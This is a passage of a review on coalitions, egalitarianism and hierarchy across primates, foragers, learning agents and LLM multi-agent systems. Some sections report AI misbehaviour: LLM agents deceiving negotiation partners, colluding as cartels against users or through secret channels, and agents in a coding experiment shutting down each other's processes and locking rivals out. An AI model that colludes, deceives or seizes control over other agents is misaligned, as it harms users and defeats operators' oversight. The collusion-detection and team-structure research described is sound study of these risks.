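Model 1 suits contests over status, where both allies can rise at the target's expense. Helping the strongest player is then always better, because an alliance with it wins more often and loses less often. Model 3 suits contests over a fixed prize, such as matings, that allies compete to divide. The weakest player gets 2/5 (40%) of the prize when allied with the strongest and 2/4.5 (about 44%) when allied with the middle player. The larger share makes up for the middle player's lower chance of winning only if the harm from losing is less than about 27% of the prize's value.

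A weak animal therefore has reason to join a revolution only when the prize is fixed, stronger allies take more of it, losing does little harm and allies coordinate well. If allies' strengths merely add up (a synergy of 1), the weakest animal never prefers the middle one as an ally. It also always prefers the strongest when allies split the prize equally, because a strong ally then takes no more than a weak one. Equal sharing within a coalition can therefore help keep the strongest animal on top.

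The results can reverse when losing a fight does little enough harm. In Model 3, if the harm from losing equals a fifth of the prize's value, each player prefers to help the weaker of the two that are fighting. Averaged over the three possible fights, the weakest player then earns 0.28b, the middle one 0.26b and the strongest 0.21b, compared with 0.20b, 0.27b and 0.32b without coalitions.

### Female bonobos against males

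Female bonobos often outrank males, even though males are larger and females usually leave their birth group, which leaves them few relatives nearby to help them. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three explanations using a combined 30 years of observations from six wild communities. Males submitted in 61% of 1,786 conflicts with females, but the share ranged from 18% to 100% across communities and years.

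Records of coalitions covered five communities and half of the 30 years. Females aimed 85% of their coalitions at males. They formed a coalition about once every 204 days of observation in one community and once every 11 days in another. In communities and years with more female coalitions, females won more of their conflicts with males and outranked more of them.

Surbeck and colleagues found no support for the two rival explanations of female power. The first comes from DomWorld, the simulation of winner-loser effects described earlier, in which a higher proportion of males leads to more fights between males, and repeated losses push some of them below females. The data showed no link between the proportion of males and female power. The second is that males gain less from aggression when they cannot monopolise fertile females. Females should then have more power when several show signs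 of fertility at once, but the data showed no such link either.

These results favour coalitions as the explanation for female power but do not prove it. The link between coalitions and conflicts won was clear in one version of the analysis and borderline in another, and females that already dominate males may be more willing to attack them together. The study also tested only one prediction of each rival explanation. Bonobos often split into smaller parties, and in the DomWorld model such splitting weakens the effect of extra males.

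Female coalitions did not make every community equal either. In one community in 2020, all the adult females outranked all the males, so coalitions can reverse a hierarchy without making it less steep.

### How an alliance can spread to everyone

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulated how an alliance might come to include a whole group. Each individual has a fighting ability and an *affinity* for every other member, a number that can be positive or negative. When two individuals fight, others who notice may help one of them, usually the one they have more affinity for. The helpers do not try to predict which side will win.

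A side's strength is its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number. Three fighters of ability 3 therefore have a strength of 27 and beat a lone fighter of ability 10 in 73% of fights. If their abilities were added instead, they would win 47%. For two allies, the rule is the same as a synergy of 2 in Ihara's model.

In this model, affinity rises between allies and falls between opponents after a fight, then slowly fades. Alliances appeared suddenly once individuals noticed enough fights, joined fights readily enough or remembered them for long enough. Bonabeau's model has the same kind of threshold, but its feedback builds ranks instead of alliances. An individual's success came to depend mostly on its alliance, and members of different alliances could still fare very differently.

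In the model, a single alliance took over when newcomers inherited the affinities of a parent or role model. Members of the largest alliance won more fights, so they passed on their affinities more often and the alliance grew. Within several generations it could include everyone, and success became nearly equal despite large differences in fighting ability. However, the model assumes that winners share each prize equally or give it to one of them at random. A strong member that took more than its share could restore inequality.

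In some runs, the group-wide alliance broke up soon after the last outsider had gone, because members now fought only each other. Joint victories over outsiders had strengthened the members' ties, so equality among them partly depended on having outsiders to exclude.

### Foragers who restrain their leaders

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described a human version of this alliance in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). Many hunter-gatherer societies have leaders who help the group reach agreement but cannot give orders. In Boehm's account, people in these societies still want power, but the rest of the group unites against anyone who tries to dominate. They criticise or ridicule him, ignore his orders or move away, and in extreme cases kill him. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because people who would otherwise be subordinates jointly dominate the strong.

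Critics have questioned both the mechanism and its history. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argued in 1994 that equality can also arise without the group acting together, when each person resists being dominated and insists on a fair share. James Woodburn had earlier stressed that mobile foragers can find their own food, carry weapons and leave when they wish, so they are hard to control even if they form no coalition. In 2022, Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued that early human societies probably varied, and that some were settled and unequal. If so, the equality of recent mobile foragers is a poor guide to how all humans once lived.

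Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that larger brains pushed early humans over the threshold for group-wide alliances by improving their memory and their ability to win allies. They also propose that hierarchy returned with the first civilisations because control of weapons, food and information made some individuals so powerful that the number of people opposing them mattered less. An AI agent that can cancel other agents' permissions has the same kind of advantage, however many of them oppose it.

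### Learning agents that needed contracts

Early experiments with learning agents suggested that they would not form alliances without help. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour and on every turn must give one to another player or throw it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins 1 point, and players who tie for first split it. If all three throw away all their chips, each gets 1/3. Two players who exchange chips can get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing, but either could accept a chip and give none back.

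Agents that learned independently all learned to discard their chips. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's moves, that agent learned to give chips. The agents could benefit from a reliable partner, but they did not learn to be reliable partners for each other.

The researchers then let each agent propose a contract that named a partner and a move for each of them. If two proposals matched, the software forced both agents to comply. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shut out a third that could not, and when all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair. Contracts backed by a penalty also worked, although the agents gave fewer chips. The agents learned this only when the researchers made them offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training.

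These alliances created inequality. Without contracts, three equal agents each got a third of a point. When two of them allied, those two got half a point each and the other got nothing, which raised the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.33.

### Alliances between language models

Language models can form alliances by talking, even when nothing enforces their promises. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four players with secret goals fought over a map and could negotiate in private. The LLM agents kept about 70% of their agreements and people kept 65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents also deceived the other player in 20% of negotiations. Alliances helped agents win. An agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when it could not negotiate, and to 16.7% when the researchers told it to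 deal with only one partner.

The LLM agents promised to send troops to opponents about six times as often per deal as people did. From the same starting positions, people won 41.5% of their games and the agents won 22.0%. Readiness to help is not enough to reduce differences in rank, because help can strengthen an agent that later becomes dominant as easily as it can restrain a dominant one.

In each game of *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models with hidden identities talked in pairs and voted out one player per round, and the eliminated players then chose the winner from the last two. Weaker players could easily remove a strong one, because voting carried no penalty and enough votes could remove anyone. Yet GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, when chance alone would give 14%. The others may not have recognised the threat in time, or the strongest player may also have been the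 best at finding allies, since success in this game depends on persuasion. In Ihara's model, by contrast, strength does not make a player more persuasive.

Coalition members also need to agree that they are allies. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played the board game Diplomacy and rated one another as friends or enemies. For Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek, the ratings two players gave each other matched 60–70% of the time. Joint attacks depend on orders in which one unit supports another, but all except the largest models rarely gave such orders.

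In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents running on 2024 models sort themselves into teams to answer questions. In 41.8% of runs with a simple prompt, the agents reached an arrangement that none of them preferred to leave. A prompt that guided them through the benefits and drawbacks raised this to 73.2%. The experiment is better evidence that the agents' stated preferences became consistent than that the teams were worth joining. The paper's formula penalizes coordination so heavily that each agent would score at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.2 in any team.

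A single run in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) comes closer to a coalition against a bully. The prompts made some agents selfish and others moral. One selfish agent kept attacking another selfish agent, which never hit back and tried to arrange joint hunts with the moral agents. The moral agents ignored the victim's offers, killed it once it was weak, and later killed the attacker too.

None of these experiments tests whether subordinates can restrain an agent that already has more power. The kings in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* had such power, but the simulation left out communication and coalitions. A new version could let peasants pay a fee to jointly limit how much the king takes in the next round. It could vary the number of peasants needed to test feasibility, and the fee to test profitability. If the Pandit–van Schaik model applies here, peasants should stop trying to limit the king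 when either is too high, even if all of them would be better off with the limit.

### When allies turn on everyone else

Agents that can unite against a bully can also unite against other agents or the people they work for. This danger remains even when the alliance includes every agent. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that such an alliance may be efficient for its members but a cartel to everyone outside it.

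Suppose two agents sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus the total number of units they produce. If each maximises its own profit given what the other produces, they make 4 units each, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they agree to make only 3 each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. The sellers are still equal, but buyers pay 50% more per unit and get fewer units. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* found that LLM agents tended to cooperate in a market game of this type when the prompt covered several rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum.

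Agents may also know that an arrangement is unfair. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) sorts agents' stated reasons into categories including strategic advantage, the idea that others will get their chance later, and acknowledgement of unfairness.

In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, an operator could prevent collusion by refusing to enforce contracts. This is no longer enough, because language models can ally through conversation alone, but operators can still look for the effects of collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) gives agents secret channels to see whether their behaviour changes, and measures how far a coalition's actions depart from what would best serve the team's shared goal. This measure can expose members who harm the team for their own benefit, but it won't detect a whole team colluding against its users unless the shared goal includes the users'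 interests.

Another approach is to look for alliances in the models' internal activity. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) measures how much each agent's activity reveals about every other agent's, then divides the group where these links are weakest. One of its experiments placed 12 learning agents in three teams and swapped two of them between teams partway through training. The method requires access to the models' internals, which an operator will not have for another company's agents. Agents working on the same task might also show similar activity without colluding, so a detected group warrants investigation but does not prove wrongdoing. *PROVE* (2026) instead aims to reduce collusion over long interactions by training agents on verified evidence.

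A more basic safeguard is to let coalitions block harmful decisions without letting them take from others. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compares these two powers in games where a language model represented three groups with conflicting interests. When two votes out of three were enough, GPT-4.1 agents passed 15 of 24 offers, all at the third group's expense. When all three had to agree, they passed only two, and both benefited everyone.

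The veto protected the minority but left most games without an agreement. In 60 later games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, representatives voted for every offer that helped all three groups and vetoed every offer that would have reduced their own group's points. The problem was the agent that chose the offers. Half of the available plans would have benefited everyone, but it put one of these to the vote in only 6 games. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about what random choice would produce.

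## Group size and position in the network

Members of a coalition need to know whom they can rely on, which gets harder as a group grows. The number of pairs rises from 10 in a group of five to 1,225 in a group of 50. Apart from alliances, small groups may also stay more equal because individuals who always fight do badly in them.

### Hawks and doves

Lin and Schank (2022), in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, explored this second reason with a version of the hawk-dove game in which hawks always press, doves always yield, and two doves share the prize. If the prize is worth b and a fight costs c, the average payoffs are:

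| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (b − c)/2 | b |
| Dove | 0 | b/2 |

In a large population where everyone meets at random, hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks equals the prize divided by the cost (b/c). With a prize of 6 and a cost of 12, half the population should be hawks.

Lin and Schank simulated up to 10,000 agents that lived in groups and played only against members of their own group. An agent that had collected 30 points could produce one offspring, which nearly always had its parent's strategy and stayed in the group. A group that reached its maximum size split at random into two.

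When groups had a maximum size of 12 to 20, only 10–12% of the agents were hawks, instead of the predicted 50%. The share rose by 2 to 4 percentage points for every ten members added to the maximum, and was still well below 50% at a maximum of 80. In a single well-mixed population, hawks would become this rare only if the harm from a fight were eight or nine times the value of the prize. Group size therefore removes the basic game's prediction that egalitarian societies need very harmful fights, which doesn't fit tolerant macaques because their fights are mild.

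The likely reason is that small groups differ more from one another. Hawks do best within a group of mostly doves, but a group of doves gains an average of 3 points per member in each round and a group of hawks loses 3. Dove groups therefore grow and split, while hawk groups have no young. When a group of 12 with two hawks splits in half, both hawks end up on the same side 45% of the time, leaving the other half with none. In a group of 80 with 13 hawks, the chance that all the hawks end up on one side is less than one in 10,000.

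This works only if offspring stay in the group where they were born. When Lin and Schank moved more of them to random groups, the share of hawks rose towards the level predicted for a mixed population. In small groups, the share reached that level only when more than half the young dispersed, and it rose above it when even more did.

However, the share of hawks is a poor measure of despotism. In a group made up only of hawks, no member gives way and each wins half its fights, so the hierarchy has a steepness of 0. Doves also differ from tolerant macaques in that they never fight back. The model explains why small groups might fight less, but not why their subordinates would fight back.

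The evidence from primates that larger groups are more despotic is suggestive at best. Lin and Schank point out that groups of rhesus and Japanese macaques average about 41 animals, while groups of Tonkean macaques have 10 to 30. But groups of stump-tailed macaques, which are fairly tolerant, can reach 60, and the figure of 2 to 15 for bonobos includes temporary parties. Spicher and colleagues found that larger groups have steeper hierarchies, although more complete records can also raise measured steepness.

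Among AI agents, the closest match would be population-based training that uses small, separate groups and copies successful networks only within each group. The result does not apply to LLM agents that just work in small teams, because a strategy that succeeds does not become more common among them.

### Gossip and the limit of 150

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, start from the problem of keeping a coalition together. Their model represents the 15 males in a band of foragers. Each has a dominance score that combines his drive and ability to dominate with his resentment at being dominated, and that peaks at age 25. The strength of a coalition of N members is the sum of their scores multiplied by a gossip factor,

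γ = γₘₐₓ / (1 + (N/150)ʰ).

Here γₘₐₓ stands for language skill, and h sets how sharply gossip loses its effect as a coalition grows past 150. With h = 2, a coalition of 15 keeps 99% of γₘₐₓ, one of 150 keeps half, and one of 300 keeps a fifth. An individual joins a coalition if his joining makes it stronger and the coalition's combined score is higher than his own.

Since gossip works almost as well among 15 people as among two, every recruit strengthens the coalition, and it grows until it includes the whole band. The coalition can outrank the strongest individual once γₘₐₓ exceeds roughly his share of the band's total score. In the main simulation, the whole band first took control when γₘₐₓ reached about 0.15, but an unusually strong male in his prime could still take over. Above about 0.35, the band stayed in control. Free-riding raised the first threshold only slightly, to about 0.18.

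The limit of 150 is an assumption, based on an estimate of how many people someone can gossip with often enough to maintain trust. When Calmettes and Weiss simulated 1,500 individuals and made gossip lose its effect sharply (h = 6), about ten coalitions of 150 formed, mostly because they had set the limit at 150. When the decline was gradual enough, one coalition could include all 1,500.

The simulation has no chiefs either. Calmettes and Weiss suggest that rivalry between coalitions could bring leaders back, but they also mention larger societies that kept an egalitarian ethos, such as the Iroquois Confederation. They assume equality inside the coalition, arguing that members would punish anyone who tried to dominate them. Gavrilets and colleagues' model of group-wide alliances also assumes equality among members.

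Language models can exchange messages with far more than 150 others, but they may still struggle to agree. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that the pull of the majority on a model tends to weaken as the group grows, and that groups above a certain size tend to split. If m is the majority's lead, an agent adopts the majority's opinion with probability

½ (1 + tanh(βm)),

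where β is the strength of the pull. Suppose 60% of agents hold one opinion and 40% the other, so that m is 0.2. With β = 2, 69% of agents will choose the majority's opinion next time, and the lead grows. With β = 0.8, only 58% will, and it shrinks. Consensus is possible only when β is above 1.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that β falls below 1 at about 50 agents for Llama-3-70B, while more capable models could still agree in groups of about 1,000, the largest tested. The paper attributes the limit to how models perceive large groups. A group can agree to follow one leader, so the ability to agree does not guarantee equality. But subordinates who cannot agree on whom to oppose will find it hard to restrain a dominant agent.

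### Who does the work in a large group

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks, and gave larger groups more tasks. In the main runs, every agent was a copy of GPT-4o-mini. The researchers measured effort by counting *claims*, meaning intermediate outputs such as a proposed solution, a correction, an objection or a merger of earlier claims.

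| Agents | Gini coefficient of effort | Share of the most active tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 21% |
| 128 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 512 | 0.39 | 29% |

The figures for eight agents need care because a tenth of eight is less than one agent, and one agent's equal share is already 12.5%. The Gini coefficient also slightly underestimates inequality in small groups, but the usual correction raises 0.20 only to 0.23, so most of the increase remains.

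A more serious problem is that Venkatesh and Cui compare the top tenth's share with an equal split, even though a random split would also be unequal. In a large group, chance alone would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.20 if agents made an average of eight claims each, and about 0.39 if they made an average of two. Part of the trend could therefore appear because agents in larger groups made fewer claims each.

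There is some evidence that more than luck is involved, since agents preferred to build on claims that others had already built on. This is a form of *preferential attachment*, in which whatever already has many connections gains new ones faster. In the study's model, the chance that an agent picks a claim is proportional to xᵝ, where x is the claim's past activity (this β is unrelated to the one for consensus). For GPT-4o-mini, β was 0.16, so a claim with ten times the activity of another was about 1.4 times as likely to be picked. This mild preference can build up over a long discussion. Effort was also more concentrated in conditions where the preference was stronger.

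The shape of the network mattered at least as much as its size. The most active tenth of agents did 17% of the work in a chain, 21% in a layered hierarchy, and 32% in both a star, where one agent is at the centre, and a fully connected group, where every agent can communicate with every other. Work can therefore become concentrated without a central agent, perhaps because all agents in a fully connected group can see and join the same busy discussions.

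These results don't show that the busiest agents had power. An agent may make many claims because others rely on its judgement, or because it keeps correcting their mistakes. In the Cleanup game described earlier, the agents that did most of the cleaning were the worst off. The agents in this study, by contrast, had no individual rewards to lose. They also kept no memory between runs, so a busy agent could not carry its position into the next task. The replays used to calculate counterfactual credit would be a better test of power, since they show how much the final answer depends on each agent.

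The concentration of work also depended on how the software managed the discussion. In large groups, agents opened new lines of argument much faster than they merged old ones. Venkatesh and Cui therefore added a rule that made agents merge their work when too many lines were open. The most active agents then did a smaller share of the work, and success rates rose by a relative 2% to 12%, depending on the task and network.

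### Networks that agents build themselves

Power is easier to see when agents decide whom to listen to. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, each network began with four unconnected agents, two from each of two types, and grew over 100 steps. One agent wrote a message to persuade another to connect, and the recipient decided how much text, how many rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to give the connection.

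Software chose which agents met, and it favoured types that had already communicated a lot. If one type made up half the agents but had received 80% of the communication, the software would pick it as the next recipient between 50% and 80% of the time, depending on a setting. Some preferential attachment was therefore part of the design, though the agents' own decisions could strengthen or weaken it.

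The researchers measured a type's influence by dividing the communication it sent by what it received. When the types were a stronger and a weaker model, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger one usually became more central. The paper calls this "capability-aligned" dominance. It can help the group because more agents hear from those most likely to be right.

The results changed when the prompt gave the types different roles. Explainers became more central than Verifiers, and Proponents in a debate became more central than Opponents, even though all ran on the same model. The same roles generally stayed more central even when the researchers gave them a weaker model than their counterparts. The paper calls this a *glass ceiling*, after the invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of senior jobs.

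The term fits best when the less central agents are more capable. Even then, the measure may exaggerate the effect, because explaining involves sending information and verifying involves receiving it. A Verifier could score low on influence and still decide which explanations the group accepts.

Position did, however, affect what the group came to believe. The researchers held the finished networks fixed and let the agents communicate for five more rounds. Correct answers spread when the central agents were reliable, and false claims spread when they were not. Reducing the weight of messages from Explainers to Verifiers modestly improved truthfulness when the central agents were unreliable, but lowered it when they were reliable. An operator therefore needs to know which agents are reliable before adjusting such a network, and cannot infer this from how central they are.

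### When popularity is visible

Agents can also produce inequality without communicating directly. In the rerun of Music Lab described earlier, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, each agent chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw nothing about earlier choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles listed either in random order or by popularity.

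The table compares people with reasoning models and with models that answer directly.

| Population | Gini coefficient without counts | Increase with counts, random order | Increase with counts, sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Other models | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.443 |
| People | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.311 |

Visible popularity raised inequality less among reasoning models than among people, but more among non-reasoning models than among people. Both kinds of model started with more inequality than people did, so the increases are more informative than the totals.

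Which songs won also depended heavily on early luck. When the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. With the small model Gemma 3 4B, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998). In 15 of 16 groups of people, later choices matched independent appeal more closely than earlier choices did, but the models showed no consistent shift of this kind.

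The comparison with people is rough because people listened to different songs and decided whether to download them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. Unlike most of the models, people also favoured titles near the top of a list even when its order was random, so sorting may have raised inequality among people for reasons other than popularity.

The inequality here was between songs, but an agent that picks partners from a ranked list faces a similar choice. If agents choose partners the way they recommended songs, early luck could decide who gets most of the later work. Looking at more candidates may reduce the effect of early luck. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, their recommendations stayed closer to the songs' independent appeal.

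### Size, visibility and choice of contacts

The Music Lab rerun gives the cleanest evidence on visibility because it compared groups of the same size, so the extra inequality cannot have come from adding agents. Venkatesh and Cui varied group size, but in a fully connected network, each agent in a larger group also has more claims to see and more agents to contact. Comparing short and long chains would help separate the effect of group size from the effect of these extra claims and contacts, since an agent in a chain deals only with its neighbours, however long the chain is.

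The effect of letting agents choose their contacts freely is the least certain. In the glass-ceiling study, agents decided how much to invest in a connection, but the software decided whom they met. Running the same agents with contacts offered at random would show how much of the centralisation came from their own decisions. A third version could let each agent choose from a complete list, with and without information about who is already popular.

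Group size may matter mostly because it affects how often the same individuals meet and how many others they can keep track of. Lin and Schank's small groups lost their advantage when the young moved away, and in Bonabeau's model the switch to hierarchy depends on how often agents fight. A group of 512 agents contains 130,816 pairs, most of which will never interact during a short task, so its agents cannot learn from experience how to treat each of the others, as agents in Rachum and colleagues' groups of six did. They have to rely on roles, labels or popularity, so a visible sign of status could affect a large group more than a small one.

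## What hierarchy is good for

Steep hierarchies do not always prevent cooperation. In *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026) placed a platform with two food trays out of reach of captive macaques of six species. A loose string ran through loops on the platform. If two monkeys pulled its ends at the same time, the platform moved within reach and both could eat, but if one pulled alone, the string slipped out and neither got anything.

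Nearly every group had 600 trials, in which any trained members could take part. The groups succeeded in 8% to 61% of them, and the more despotic ones did better. Across nine groups, the correlation between success and tolerance grade, adjusted for group size, was −0.85. But in the more despotic grades, fewer of the possible pairs cooperated at least once: 31.9% in grade 1 (the most despotic), 36.9% in grade 2, 46.1% in grade 3 and 88.8% in grade 4. In grades 1 and 2, a few pairs also cooperated far more often than the rest.

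The trays were too far apart for one monkey to reach both, so a dominant animal could not easily take its partner's share. Despotic macaques might cooperate less over food that one of them can monopolise.

### Fewer but firmer partners

Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain their result by *interdependence*, in which each animal has a stake in how another fares. A rhesus macaque relies on a few relatives and allies in fights, so it has more reason to tolerate them at close range than to tolerate others. In line with this, pairs were more likely to cooperate if they were related, tolerated each other near food, or had shown generosity in a separate food-giving test. Of these, only tolerance also predicted how often a pair cooperated.

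The researchers used an agent-based model to show how a steep hierarchy could produce such ties. In the model, an agent's liking for another rises when the other grooms it and fades when the grooming stops. At a steepness of 1, strong bonds formed almost only between agents of close rank, and they lasted longer than at a steepness of 0.2. This supports the claim that steep hierarchies lead to fewer, firmer bonds, but the model includes no joint task, so it doesn't test whether those bonds lead to cooperation.

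Nine groups are a small sample, and they differed in more than social style. The Japanese macaques (grade 1) numbered about 170, while the groups of crested macaques (grade 4) had four to six members. About 16 Japanese macaques took part in the string test, which makes 120 possible pairs, whereas six animals make only 15. In 600 trials, most of 15 pairs can cooperate once much more easily than most of 120 can. The correlation of −0.85 takes group size into account, but the percentages of pairs that cooperated do not.

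The grades were also an imperfect guide to how these groups behaved. Steepness correlated only weakly with grade across both sexes (−0.33), but more strongly among adult females (−0.61). When the researchers scattered peanuts over a small area, the despotic groups tended to share it more readily than the tolerant ones, the opposite of what their grades predict. The study is good evidence that some pairs in despotic species cooperate well, but weaker evidence that despotism is the reason.

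### Who pays for peace

An older argument for hierarchy is that settled ranks spare animals repeated fights. If two animals know who would win, the weaker one can step aside before either gets hurt. Altschul links stable hierarchies to less conflict and better health.

As in Chicken, taking turns would save just as much, whereas a fixed ranking makes the subordinate bear the cost of the peace.

Leadership can also leave followers worse off. Altschul describes how an alpha male chimpanzee may lead his group to a concentrated patch of food that he can monopolise, although the group as a whole would eat better where food is spread out. The followers avoid a dispute about where to go but eat less. A fair assessment of a hierarchy would count such losses and compare the hierarchy with other ways of settling disputes as well as with constant fighting.

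### Managers and teams of equals

This comparison is easier with AI agents, because researchers can give the same task to teams with and without a leader. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. The table shows how each type of team performed relative to a single agent.

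| Task | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on the web | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Whether a task could be split up mattered much more than whether the team had an orchestrator. In financial analysis, agents can study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps, while a centralised team wasted effort by giving each step to a different agent. Extra agents also tended not to help once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks, and as models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more kinds of task.

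Orchestrators had a clearer advantage in containing errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew by a factor of 4.4 in centralised teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams and 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately without checking each other. These figures are for the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents wrote. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Centralised teams also took more turns, averaging 27.7, compared with 26.1 for decentralised teams and 7.2 for a single agent.

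An orchestrator does several jobs, so these results do not show which of its powers help. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) varied only the manager's power to demand revisions. Teams of five agents wrote two reports on each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles. For one report, the manager could make the other agents revise their work up to twice, while for the second it could only comment.

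A panel of five language models rated the reports from the flat teams slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and clearer. The teams whose manager could demand revisions used 51.5% more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. These teams' first drafts were as good as the flat teams' reports by every measure of the text. When told to revise, the writer kept most of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". The difference in ratings may be too small for readers to care about, since two people who compared 20 pairs of reports chose the flat team's version in 21 of 39 clear choices.

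Agachan and colleagues recommend letting managers demand revisions only when they can verify the work. Their experiment supports ruling out demands when managers can't verify it. The experiment does not show that demands based on verification help, because the laptop specifications were the only part of the reports that could easily be checked, and nearly every report already had them right.

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found that flat teams of small models scored an average of 5.26 percentage points higher than teams with a leader on four question-answering tests, though the difference was clear on only two. The flat teams decided by majority vote, while a leader could overrule the majority, so the advantage may have come from voting.

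A team can also have structure without a boss. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran 25,000 tasks and found that agents did best when they worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles. They outperformed centrally coordinated teams by 14% and fully autonomous ones by 44%, although weaker models did better with a rigid structure. Sometimes a single agent is a better choice than a team. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) cites Tran and Kiela's finding that one agent matches or beats several kinds of team when both are given the same amount of reasoning.

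### When one agent knows best

Equality can lead a group to worse decisions when one member knows much more than the others. In Pappu, El and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of four ranked supplies by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. One agent had expert information. The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's own, and 82% more when the researchers told everyone who the expert was. The other agents tended to propose compromises instead of adopting the expert's view, and larger teams did worse.

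The same habit protected teams from sabotage. When one agent was told to push for the worst possible ranking, the results hardly suffered, probably because the others diluted its influence too. Letting a leader decide alone would end the compromises but also remove this protection.

The Moon task used small, old models, and stronger ones did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, teams scored 28% and their best member scored 29%. Teams scored 36% when they knew which agent had the most expertise on each question. This supports letting influence shift between agents as the questions change, which a fixed hierarchy does not allow.

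### Assigned authority and acquired dominance

An operator can put one agent in charge of certain decisions and end that authority when the task is done. Dominance that an agent acquires by winning contests or blocking others doesn't come with these limits. Altschul makes a similar distinction in people between leadership, which a group grants because it needs a leader, and domineering behaviour, which relies on force. He warns that leaders can also be coercive.

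Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which large groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some groups had a "CEO" whose assignments the others were supposed to follow, but this made little difference. The title alone did not provide useful coordination, and the games were bad with or without a CEO.

In another experiment, three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None was in charge, and at first none knew about the others. They began to shut down each other's processes, and in many runs one agent locked the others out. This stopped the fighting, much as a settled rank does, but it did not show that the winner's language was the best. Agents could also end the conflict without force. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most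 runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

### A test for harmful dominance

Four questions can help operators tell useful authority from harmful dominance, whether they assigned an agent its position or the agent acquired it.

To find out whether a ranking improves the group's results, the operator should run the same tasks on the same budget with the ranking, without it, and with a single agent. The comparison should include what subordinates lose. For example, if one agent always gets the processor first, its user's job may finish sooner while three other users wait.

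**Does influence follow competence on the task?** The operator can test each agent alone, then check whose answers the group adopts. Giving the leading role to a different model shows whether influence depends on ability or on the role, since roles can keep capable agents at the edge of a network. The relevant competence depends on the job. In Kim and colleagues' web-search tests, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. An orchestrator may therefore be the right agent to assign tasks but not to decide the final answer.

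**Do senior agents heed subordinates' correct objections?** *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents acting as conference chairs, who read a research paper and four reviews and then decided whether to accept the paper. Three vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision, and one specific review, the planted objection, argued for it. The chairs followed the vague majority in 48% of cases. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the real decision in 31%, so the reviews probably account for about 17 percentage points. Telling the chairs to judge independently reduced the 48% to 28%.

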